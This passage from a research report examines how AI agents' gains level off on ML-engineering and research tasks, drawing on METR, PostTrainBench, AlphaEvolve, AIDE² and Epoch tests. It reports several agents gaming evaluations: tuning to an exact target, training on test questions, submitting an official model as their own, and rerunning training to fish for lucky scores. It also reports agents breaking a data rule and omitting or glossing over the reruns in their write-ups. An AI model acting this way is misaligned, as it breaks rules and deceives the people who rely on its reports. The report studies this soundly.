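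The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed five changes from each of the two best agents and judged whether they could go into the shared program. These are the larger ones:

| Model | Change | Gain in the agent's own scoring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shorten the schedule by 60 steps and give the last stage a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Merge, good |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Let the model look back over less text in the last stage | about 0.6% | Merge, less general |
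| Claude Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss touches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's weights over time for the final test | 0.5% | Merge, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze large parts of the model once the loss is within 0.001 of the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
| GPT-5.5 | Prepare the training data faster | 0.4% | Merge, good |

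The agents' own scoring overstates their total gains. By that scoring, GPT-5.5's five changes add up to at least 1.6 per cent, but the re-validated total is about 1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8's changes add up to about 1.9 per cent, compared with 1.5 per cent when re-validated.

The maintainer would merge about 70 per cent of the ideas, but these account for only roughly 60 per cent of the speed-up for Claude Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent for GPT-5.5. The useful gains are therefore about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, which would have cost about $2,250 and $1,250 in human labour at METR's rate.

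The two rejected tricks work only because the contest has an exact target, a loss of 3.28. Freezing parts of a model late in training is usually reasonable, but GPT-5.5 tied it so closely to that number that it would be useless to someone training to a different target. METR regards such changes as a mild form of reward hacking, in which an agent passes a test without doing what the test is meant to measure.

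Apart from that, the agents mostly tuned settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, mostly by trying different combinations of a few numbers, and Claude Opus 4.8 was still trying dozens of settings after its last successful change. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it less likely than human contributions to help with other models. The data-loading change, which he called the "coolest one", was an exception. GPT-5.5 found it by studying how long each training step took, much as a human engineer would. METR adds that large gains have become rarer for everyone over the past year.

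### Logarithmic first, then nearly flat

METR calls the agents' progress L-shaped, but it also describes the curves of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as roughly logarithmic into the thousands of dollars. METR's sensitivity test, which recalculates the horizons of the two best agents under three assumed costs of human progress, helps to reconcile these descriptions. The table adds to METR's figures each agent's gain at its horizon, found by dividing the horizon by the human cost of a 1 per cent gain.

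| Human cost of 1% | Claude Opus 4.8: horizon | Claude Opus 4.8: gain there | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

From $160 to $2,300, GPT-5.5 gained about 0.2 points each time its spending doubled. The next two doublings, up to $9,400, added 0.02 points in total, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 0.25 points per doubling up to $3,300 and only about 0.12 points in total after that. Both curves are compatible with logarithmic returns up to two or three thousand dollars and then flatten.

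The table's $14,400 horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 is well above METR's $10,000 limit per run, so it must be an extrapolation. It apparently holds the agent's final score constant after the money ran out. If Claude Opus 4.8 would have improved its score further with a larger budget, its true horizon at that human cost is higher.

The flat stretches are also weaker evidence of a plateau than they look. If GPT-5.5 had kept gaining 0.2 points per doubling, it would have added about 0.4 points between $2,300 and $9,400, the size of a single good find such as the data-loading change. Claude Opus 4.8's shortfall by $10,000 is about 0.3 points, less than one such find. With one run per model, METR cannot tell whether an agent had run out of ideas or was unlucky for a few days.

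The human cost affects an agent's horizon most where the agent's curve is still rising. Raising the human cost from $2,500 to $5,000 would only about double the two horizons, to roughly $4,700 for GPT-5.5 and $7,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. Lowering it to $1,000 cuts Claude Opus 4.8's horizon from $3,300 to $120, which is below GPT-5.5's.

### How fair the comparison is

Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most agent runs. METR blames its own harness, which kept all 32 chips available throughout and so encouraged agents to run unnecessary experiments. The estimate for humans leaves out hardware, but this makes little difference. One contributor's hardware cost $3,000 over 18 records, or about $170 per record, which is around 5 per cent of the labour cost.

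Cheaper experiments would hardly change the result. If each agent had reached its final gain at no cost, a human would still match GPT-5.5's 0.94 per cent for $2,350 and Claude Opus 4.8's 1.44 per cent for $3,600, so the horizons would rise by only $50 and $300. The horizons are limited by how much the agents found, so a better harness would have to help them find more improvements. METR thinks lower costs alone are unlikely to do that.

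Other omissions make METR's estimate of human effort too low. One of the interviewed contributors estimated that he had spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas in general. This adds 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the records themselves. METR left out this time, the work behind any published papers the contributors drew on, and the efforts of people who tried to set a record and never did. METR takes some reassurance from the fact that 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90 per cent of the speed-up, but all 38 set at least one record. If human progress took twice as many hours as METR estimates, both horizons roughly double.

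The human line also tracks a changing group rather than one person, since contributors join when they have an idea and can leave when they run out. At METR's rate, Claude Opus 4.8's horizon of $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work, but one of the interviewed contributors needed about 70 hours for his first record, mostly to learn the program and the submission process. Someone new to the speedrun would probably not set a record in 22 hours. For a laboratory without a speedrun expert, the agent would therefore remain the better buy beyond the $3,300 horizon. A series of different agents, each continuing from the previous one's program, would be a closer match to the human line.

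Starting from record 78 put the agents at a slight disadvantage, because it already contained improvements that AI systems had found. An older record would have avoided this, but when METR started runs from record 12, set in November 2024, agents used later records that were in their training data. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and added the main idea of record 14. GPT-5.5 did not mention any records, but several of its changes closely resembled records 18, 22 and 24. METR excluded these runs from its results.

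Remembered solutions can also produce an L-shaped curve. An agent that can recall the next ten records can apply them in the first few hours, and its progress slows once it has to find something new. The runs from record 78 should be largely free of this effect, since only Claude Opus 4.8 has training data recent enough to include later records. METR asked the models about those records, and none showed any knowledge of them. This check is sensible but not conclusive, because GPT-5.5's earlier run suggests that a model can use a solution without naming it.

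### Other and newer runs

The Decoder pointed out that METR's comparison does not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. It also covers only agents working alone, although most researchers use them as assistants.

Results from other groups on the main contest vary widely. *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test from Intology, gave coding agents about 2.7 days on one eight-chip machine and compared their progress with five months of human records. The agents recovered 9.3 per cent of the human progress and used most of their computing to tune settings. But in June 2026, according to a post listed on the link-ranking site Backlist (2026), an automated system from the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. This 3 per cent cut is about twice what Claude Opus 4.8 achieved, and Recursive's system started from a faster program. At METR's rate, the same cut would have taken about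 $7,400 of human work. Nobody can place this result on a returns curve without knowing the system's costs and failed attempts.

The longest agent runs are on a separate track of the speedrun, where entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out on this track over two weeks in the spring. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human entry, but the agents could read the public submissions and built heavily on them. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Between later phases, human entrants overtook the agents, which regained the lead only after restarting with the new human methods.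 People also stepped in about 100 times, partly because Claude Opus 4.7 kept declaring itself finished. In its first session, it was idle for about 22 hours.

In August 2026, the company reported the larger experiment on the same track that gave Claude Fable 5 its 8.7-day run. This time the agents had no internet access and started from 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. These are the first-day and final results for some of the models, with the share of each gain that came after the first day:

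| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run | Share of gain after day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days | 48% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 3,240 | 3,232 | 3.7 days | 14% |

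Most of these agents were far from finished after a day. According to Prime Intellect, OpenAI's own version of the speedrun test allows less time than that. Claude Opus 4.8 is the most useful case because METR tested it too. It improved by 110 steps on the first day and by 162 over the next two, with no sign of the flattening in METR's run.

The starting points may explain much of this difference. METR's agents took over a program that dozens of people had been speeding up for almost two years. Prime Intellect's agents began 690 steps behind the human record, so many known kinds of improvement were still available, and those were mostly what the agents found. Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

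Selection also makes the late gains look more typical than they are. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. The curves leave out the cost of the discarded runs. Luck also plays a large part, since two runs of the same model in the same harness ended their first day about 54 steps apart. Because the track counts steps and there is no estimate of what the human record cost, nobody can calculate an expenditure horizon from these results.

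Prime Intellect found that the models mostly had similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single bad run or mistook their own bugs for proof that it didn't work. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed, and one late retest saved 31 steps. Once Claude Fable 5 stopped gaining from changing one setting at a time, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helped together.

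## Automated search and code-speed tests: what kind of improvement agents find

METR's agents gained mostly by tuning settings, and agents on other optimisation problems do much the same. They find shallow improvements quickly but rarely find deep ones. The shape of their returns can also depend on the search method. On one task that several groups have studied, a simple loop levelled off after a gain of about 3 per cent, while another search method gained more than twice as much.

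### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent improve the training of a language model overnight on a single graphics chip. It uses a cut-down version of nanochat, his minimal code for training such models. The investor Garry Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, describes its three main files. The first prepares the data and never changes. The second, about 630 lines long, contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop, all of which the agent may edit. The third contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes in plain language.

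The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It edits the training file.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It reads the score.
4. It keeps the edit if the score improved and otherwise restores the previous version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *AutoScientists* (2026), which ran a team of agents on the same task, gives the formula:

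bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. Measuring loss per byte keeps the comparison fair if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

Karpathy ran a private version for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss. Their gains added up, and the changes also worked on a 24-layer model. According to Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2 fell 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours before the changes to 1.80 hours after them. The new record used the same launch command as the old one, except that the model trained on 8.4 per cent less text. If training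 time is proportional to the amount of text, about three-quarters of the saving came from needing less text and the rest from faster steps.

Karpathy also published a plot of a shorter session with 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. These are most of the changes it kept, as Tan reproduces them:

| Part of the program | Changes the agent kept |
|---|---|
| Training schedule | Halve the batch size; lengthen the final slowdown; add a 5% warm-up |
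| Learning rates and starting values | Double the rate for the output layer; raise the rate for the input layer by a third; halve one starting value |
| Shape of the model | Add a layer at the same width; let more layers look back over only a short stretch of text; shorten that stretch twice; raise a constant in the position encoding |

Cunningham and Shetty report that the successful changes in the two-day run included new constants for one of the optimisers, a scaling factor in the attention layers and even a different random seed. All of these are changes to settings. Fortune (2026) notes that critics compared the system to AutoML, older software that tunes models automatically. Karpathy himself said, "It's not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)", and he found agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas. But he also called the adjustments real, and he had missed them when tuning the model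 by hand.

By comparison, the previous record cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or by 27 per cent, mainly by switching to a new training dataset. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times without success before a user found one that worked. The agent can't make this kind of change in the public version of autoresearch, because the data file is fixed. Some of the gap between shallow and deep improvements therefore comes from what the evaluator lets the agent edit.

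A second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, another 8 per cent. Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that he had told the agent to look for inspiration in the NanoGPT speedrun. It came back with a lot of tuning but also new code, including a "smear gate" and an extra connection between layers, both of which helped. The agent could implement deeper ideas once a person had shown it where to find them, much as Prime Intellect's agents did with new human records.

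Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, got a 19 per cent gain from only 37 experiments, according to Fortune, possibly because people had tuned his program less than they had tuned nanochat.

### How the gains were spread over a run

In the plot of 83 experiments, the first change the agent kept was a smaller batch size, which means the model learns from fewer examples per update but makes more updates in five minutes. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha identifies this change as the largest single gain in a session log from the same period, and most of the gains that followed were smaller.

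Some of the late gains may be luck. *AutoScientists* measured a standard deviation of about 0.001 bits per byte between runs that differed only in their random seed. The plain loop trains once per change and keeps any change that improves the score, so it will sometimes keep one that does nothing. When Karpathy's agent retried earlier successes in a later session, the 5 per cent warm-up no longer helped.

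Other groups have since run the loop for longer. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), the loop started at 1.0069 bits per byte and levelled off near 0.9767 after about 255 experiments, a gain of 3.0 per cent. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* records a similar gain of 2.8 per cent in one of Karpathy's overnight sessions, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. On the same type of chip and with the same five-minute limit, the search method proposed in *Large Discovery Models* reached 0.9342, a gain of 7.2 per cent. The comparison shows one example run of each method, and it may be biased because it comes from the paper that proposes the better-performing method. Still, there was clearly room for improvement when the plain loop levelled off.

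*Rehearse* (2026) found that returns diminished less sharply in experiments that ran for 30 minutes instead of five. Over five repeats, the plain loop gained an average of 3.3 per cent after 30 experiments and 7.1 per cent after 100. More than half of the gain came after the 30th experiment, although the gain per experiment halved, from 0.11 points to 0.05.

However, an average can hide flat stretches in the individual runs. Suppose each of five runs improves only once, by 7 per cent, the first at experiment 10 and the others at experiments 30, 50, 70 and 90. The average then rises by 1.4 points every 20 experiments, even though each run is flat before and after its jump. This may be part of the explanation here, since *Rehearse* indicates that one change dominates the gains on nanochat.

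*Rehearse* also tested whether the loop lacked ideas or chose badly among them. When the model proposed several ideas and ran the first, the final gain was 6.9 per cent, slightly below the plain loop's. When it predicted which idea would work best and ran that one, the gain rose to 8.4 per cent. The full method, which adds a store to this prediction step, gained 8.9 per cent by the 30th experiment, more than the plain loop gained in 100. On this task, choosing better among ideas helped, but generating more of them did not. Better selection also produces gains earlier, so an agent that searches well may have a sharper L than one that searches badly, but its gains level off at a higher point.

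The clearest L-shaped returns by number of ideas come from the ten-week run on image recognition. Safdar and Saadeldin divide its first phase into three stretches. The first six ideas brought the agent within a few points of the best accuracy it would reach in that phase. Most of the next seven worked, but each gained little. Few of the last 29 helped, and those that did added fractions of a point. The researchers attribute this pattern to the agent having no signal that it had exhausted a set of options and should try a different kind of idea.

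### Benchmarks for faster code

Three benchmarks from 2025 test whether agents can make existing software run faster. GSO gives an agent a code library and a slow test program. The agent passes if it achieves at least 95 per cent of the library developers' speed-up. SWE-fficiency sets similar tasks but gives partial credit, dividing the agent's speed-up by the expert's. AlgoTune asks for faster versions of functions from mathematics, physics and computer science, and compares them with reference code that calls standard libraries.

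| Benchmark | Tasks | Human reference | Leading agents at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | Developers' own optimisation | Passed fewer than 5% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | Experts' own optimisation | Less than 0.15 of the experts' speed-up |
| AlgoTune | 154 | Standard library code | 1.72 times as fast as the reference |

These scores are from 2025 models, but it still matters which reference the agents were compared with. They beat code that nobody had specially optimised but fell far short of people who had set out to optimise it.

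According to Cunningham and Shetty, agents tested on GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, MLGym, achieve "surface-level speedups" but "fail to discover algorithmic innovations". Shetty also led the work on GSO, so their summary of that benchmark isn't independent. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Final Scores*, a newer evaluation of seven frontier models on 36 long research and engineering tasks. The best solutions mainly adapted or combined established techniques, and new methods were rare. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model.

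One of AlgoTune's largest gains shows how much a shallow change can achieve. The task is to compute the communicability of every pair of points in a network, a measure of how well the two are connected when all routes between them count and longer ones count less. For points p and q, it is

C_pq = Σ_j v_pj · v_qj · e^(w_j)

where the w_j are the eigenvalues of the network's table of connections and the v_pj are the entries of its eigenvectors. For a network of 300 points, there are 90,000 pairs and 300 terms in each sum, so a program that computes them one at a time takes 27 million steps. In plain Python, each step carries a large overhead, because the computer has to work out what kind of data it is handling before it can multiply two numbers.

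The same sums can also take the form of a single matrix product:

C = V · e^W · Vᵀ

Here V holds the eigenvectors, and e^W is a diagonal table of the values e^(w_j). A program can pass this product to BLAS, a standard set of matrix routines that specialists have tuned for decades. The formula stays the same and the amount of arithmetic is similar, but the overhead almost disappears. Cunningham and Shetty report that in AlgoTune, replacing plain Python with BLAS calls made the program 142 times as fast. An experienced programmer would know this trick, and it requires no insight into networks.

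Suppose the original program takes 142 milliseconds, the library call cuts this to 1 millisecond, and a newly invented algorithm then halves it to 0.5 milliseconds. Plotted in milliseconds, the library call accounts for 141 of the 141.5 milliseconds saved, and the new algorithm barely shows. On a logarithmic axis, where every halving covers the same distance, the library call counts as about 7.1 halvings and the new algorithm as one. A deep improvement that comes late can therefore look like part of a plateau just because the evaluator used a linear time axis.

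How much a single lucky find raises a benchmark score also depends on how the benchmark averages its tasks. If an agent speeds up one task in ten by a factor of 142 and leaves the others unchanged, the ordinary average speed-up is 15.1. AlgoTune uses the harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of their relative running times and gives 1.11 in this case. A tenfold gain on that one task would have produced almost the same score, 1.10, so an agent needs gains on many tasks to score well.

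### Systems that beat expert work

Automated search has also improved code that experts had already optimised. AlphaEvolve, which Google introduced in 2025, keeps a collection of programs with their scores. It shows some of them to Gemini models, asks for modified versions, tests these automatically and adds promising ones to the collection. Because it doesn't always build on the current best program, it can pursue changes that the keep-or-discard rule would discard. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini's training by 23 per cent. It also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power, a scale at which even a single gain with no follow-up can be very valuable.

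TTT-Discover, from January 2026, trains the model while it searches for a solution to one problem. The model writes many candidate solutions, a test scores them, and training on those scores makes good solutions more likely. Its kernel for TriMul, an operation in the protein-structure program AlphaFold, was over 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task described its strategy as "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". Most human entries did less to merge complex operations into one. An agent can therefore beat experts by carrying out a known strategy more thoroughly, without a deep idea.

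These successes don't establish the shape of returns. AlphaEvolve's 23 per cent and TTT-Discover's 15 per cent are final gains, and each could have come in the first hour or built up steadily until the budget ran out. TTT-Discover's developers put its cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, which gives only one point on a curve of gains against spending.

### An agent that rewrites its own harness

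*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026), a paper from the company Weco AI, does show scores step by step. It describes AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent. AIDE² starts from a stripped-down version of AIDE, the tree-search harness that also appeared in RE-Bench. At each step, an outer agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proposes a new version, which runs on Gemini 3 Flash and attempts a fixed set of research tasks on a fixed budget. The system keeps the new version if its average score on hidden data beats the best so far. The underlying models never change, so any gain comes from the harness.

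Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Five of the seven accepted rewrites came at step 28 or later, so this run doesn't look L-shaped. Two other complete runs accepted fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

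But the score that decides which rewrites to keep can also rise by luck, since the system picks the highest of many noisy results. The researchers therefore tested three of the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
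| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

Here the curve flattens much more. On ALE-Bench, about 30 per cent of the gain came after step 47. On the other three benchmarks, the later agent was no better than the earlier one, within the margin of error.

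Six more runs started from the step-47 agent and lasted 50 steps each. In three of them, that agent also took over the outer role of proposing rewrites from the human-built agent, which kept it in the other three. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, close to the original run's 0.778. This could indicate a ceiling near 0.78 for this set of tasks. Scores neared their final level after about 20 steps when the self-improved agent proposed the rewrites, compared with 40 for the human-built one. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs of each too few to say which is better at improving agents.

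Several of the accepted rewrites deal with the causes of flat returns. The starting agent always built on its best solution, so nearly all of its later attempts descended from one early draft. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite. For most choices, it uses a rule called UCB1, which in its standard form picks the strategy with the highest value of

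average score + √(2 ln n / n_i)

where n is the number of choices so far and n_i is how often the agent has chosen strategy i. After 20 choices, a strategy that has averaged 0.70 over 16 tries gets a value of 1.31, and one that has averaged 0.60 over four tries gets 1.82. The agent therefore tries the second, even though its average is lower. Every five steps, it also takes its best solution and develops it with a different strategy, which gives it a way off a plateau without starting again.

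The final agent also replaced the full history of its work in each prompt with a short summary. This made prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, and left more of the budget for new attempts. On a separate set of kernel tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human-built agent.

The final agent's search rule dates from 2002, and summarising past work is common in agent design, so these rewrites, too, mostly combine established techniques. Together, they still outperformed two years of engineering on some of the tests. The comparison makes the automated system look better than it should in one respect, because the human-built agent used as the baseline also proposed the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues count steps and report no labour cost for the engineers' two years, so an expenditure horizon can't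 be calculated from their results.

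## Longer research assignments: post-training a model and writing a paper

Most of the agents described so far began with a working program and a number to improve. In three tests from 2026, agents had to do more of the research themselves, by training a model without starter code, inventing a training method, or writing a conference paper. They often left much of their budget unused, and those that kept working often gained little from the extra work.

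These two failures can look the same on a graph. Suppose two agents each have ten hours and both reach a score of 15 after two. One declares itself finished, while the other runs experiments for eight more hours and gains nothing. Both curves are flat from the second hour onwards if the graph shows score against the time allowed. The difference shows only when score is plotted against the time used, because the first agent's curve then ends at two hours while the second agent's continues flat to ten. Nobody knows whether the first agent's score would have risen. An evaluator can often deal with early stopping by prompting the agent to continue, as METR did in the speedrun, but a prompt won't help an agent that has run out of useful ideas.

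### Post-training a small model

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to post-train a small base model for a single benchmark. The agents could search the web and check their score at any time, but received no training code, data or settings. The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks. For comparison, the researchers also tested the official post-trained versions of the same models, released by companies such as Google.

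The overall score is a weighted average in which the weight of benchmark i is proportional to

1 / (official score_i − base score_i)

Closing the whole gap between the base and official models therefore adds the same amount, about 6.2 points, on every benchmark. The base models averaged 7.5 per cent and the official models 51.1. The best agent at publication in March, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2, which closes 36 per cent of the gap. These are the scores in per cent, averaged over the four base models:

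| Benchmark | Base model | Base model with examples in the prompt | After training by Claude Opus 4.6 | Official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Python programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
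| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

An untrained base model scores 18.1 when its prompt includes a few worked examples. The agent's lead over that score comes entirely from function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted command for another program. On the other six benchmarks combined, the agent's models did slightly worse than the untrained models with examples.

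Rank and colleagues explain that base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, not because they lack the knowledge. A little standard training fixes this, so they expect agents to reach scores of around 30 fairly easily. Going beyond the official models' scores of about 50 would probably take reinforcement learning, training on a stronger model's answers, or a new method. On this benchmark, an agent limited to shallow improvements would therefore do well at first and then slow down.

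The agents' choice of methods also suggests that their improvements were shallow. They could train however they liked, but every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, training on examples of good answers. Only Claude models tried reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and is rewarded for correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent. The agents mostly rewrote the same kind of training script with different data or settings. Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote three to eight versions, sometimes more.

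Agents beat the official models on a few tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. On the same benchmark, an agent's version of SmolLM3-3B scored 91 per cent, compared with 84 for the official one. But Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent had only one benchmark to train for. GPT-5.1 Codex Max also trained on this benchmark's test questions in some of its runs with three of the four base models, because the part of the dataset labelled "train" contains them. When an AI judge detects cheating, the run gets the base model's score, so the 89 per cent presumably comes from a run that the judge passed.

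### Hours used and hours left over

Many agents stopped long before their ten hours were up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically finished within two or three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 53 minutes at its medium reasoning setting. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but abandoned it because agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

Among agents with the same harness, those that worked longer tended to score higher, and the researchers suggest that getting agents to use all their time could raise scores. But the correlation may only mean that better models both work longer and train better. Comparisons within a single model point in both directions:

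| Agent | Reasoning setting | Average time used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Medium | 53 minutes | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | High | 1 hour 39 minutes | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | Medium | 4 hours 3 minutes | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | High | 5 hours 29 minutes | 17.2% |

The higher setting changes both how much the model reasons and how long it works, so even these pairs don't isolate the effect of time. Rank and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1 Codex Max did worse because it produced about twice as many tokens and had to compress its record of the work more often.

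The researchers also varied the time limit. With one hour, agents reached about 10 to 12 per cent. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving as the limit rose to ten hours, while Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours. GPT-5.1 Codex Max gained 12.2 points in ten hours, at most 4.5 of them in the first hour, and each later doubling of the time added roughly 2.6 points. Its returns look closer to logarithmic than L-shaped. Claude Opus 4.5's plateau is uncertain. Its ten-hour score had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three runs, so a further gain of a point or two after the fifth hour would have been hard to see.

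Training takes up much of the time, so a curve can also be flat at the start. In an example run that Rank and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B to write Python programs. The agent's first training job used about 203,000 examples and timed out after 5 hours and 43 minutes, 38 per cent of the way through. With about four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7 per cent on the benchmark. It then started a final round with 48 minutes to go and ended at 37.3 per cent. The whole gain came in the last four hours, the reverse of L-shaped returns, because the agent had planned its first experiment badly.

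Some agents that kept working without success eventually broke the rules. Two and a half hours into a creative-writing task, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. Around the seventh hour, after hours of failed training runs, it used them to generate data, probably because the rule had dropped out of its working memory. In another task, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train its model and submitted the official version instead.

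The March scores are already dated. They had risen quickly until then, from 9.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 about half a year later. The benchmark's leaderboard has since added GPT-5.5. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to a note on the entry, someone prompted the agent to continue each time it stopped early. Its score therefore reflects what the model can do when it uses its full time, but doesn't show how long it would have worked without prompting.

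Agents have also become better at longer tasks inside the laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), their estimated success rate without human help on the company's research tasks rose as follows between March and October:

| Human work the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate still falls as tasks get longer, but less steeply than in March. It also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and they resemble a time horizon more than a returns curve.

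### Inventing a training method

In a test that the research organisation Epoch AI reported in October 2026, each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time, 300 times the limit for one PostTrainBench task. The assignment was to develop a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents ran on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and had no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

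Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. With SDPO, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The test therefore has a fixed measure (improvement over the existing technique) and a human result to compare it with.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. But its technique made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and counted only legitimate improvements, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

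The excluded gains came from repeating nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Both agents did this as they struggled to make progress. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. The lucky timings in the speedrun were the same problem, except that each new attempt here requires a training run. The agents kept spending money after they had stopped finding real improvements, so quitting early can't explain why progress stalled.

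Owen and Bye also tested what happens when an agent has prior access to the answer. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding the method, without acknowledging its source. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several experiments went badly. In a separate run, Claude Fable 5 received the full text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

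These runs suggest that a lack of deep ideas may not be the only reason agents level off. Karpathy's agent made good use of ideas from the speedrun once he had told it where to look, but in these runs a known idea still wasn't enough. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. The results are final scores on a single problem, so they don't show how the gains built up over the GPU time or what another 3,000 hours would have added.

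### Two unpublished research questions

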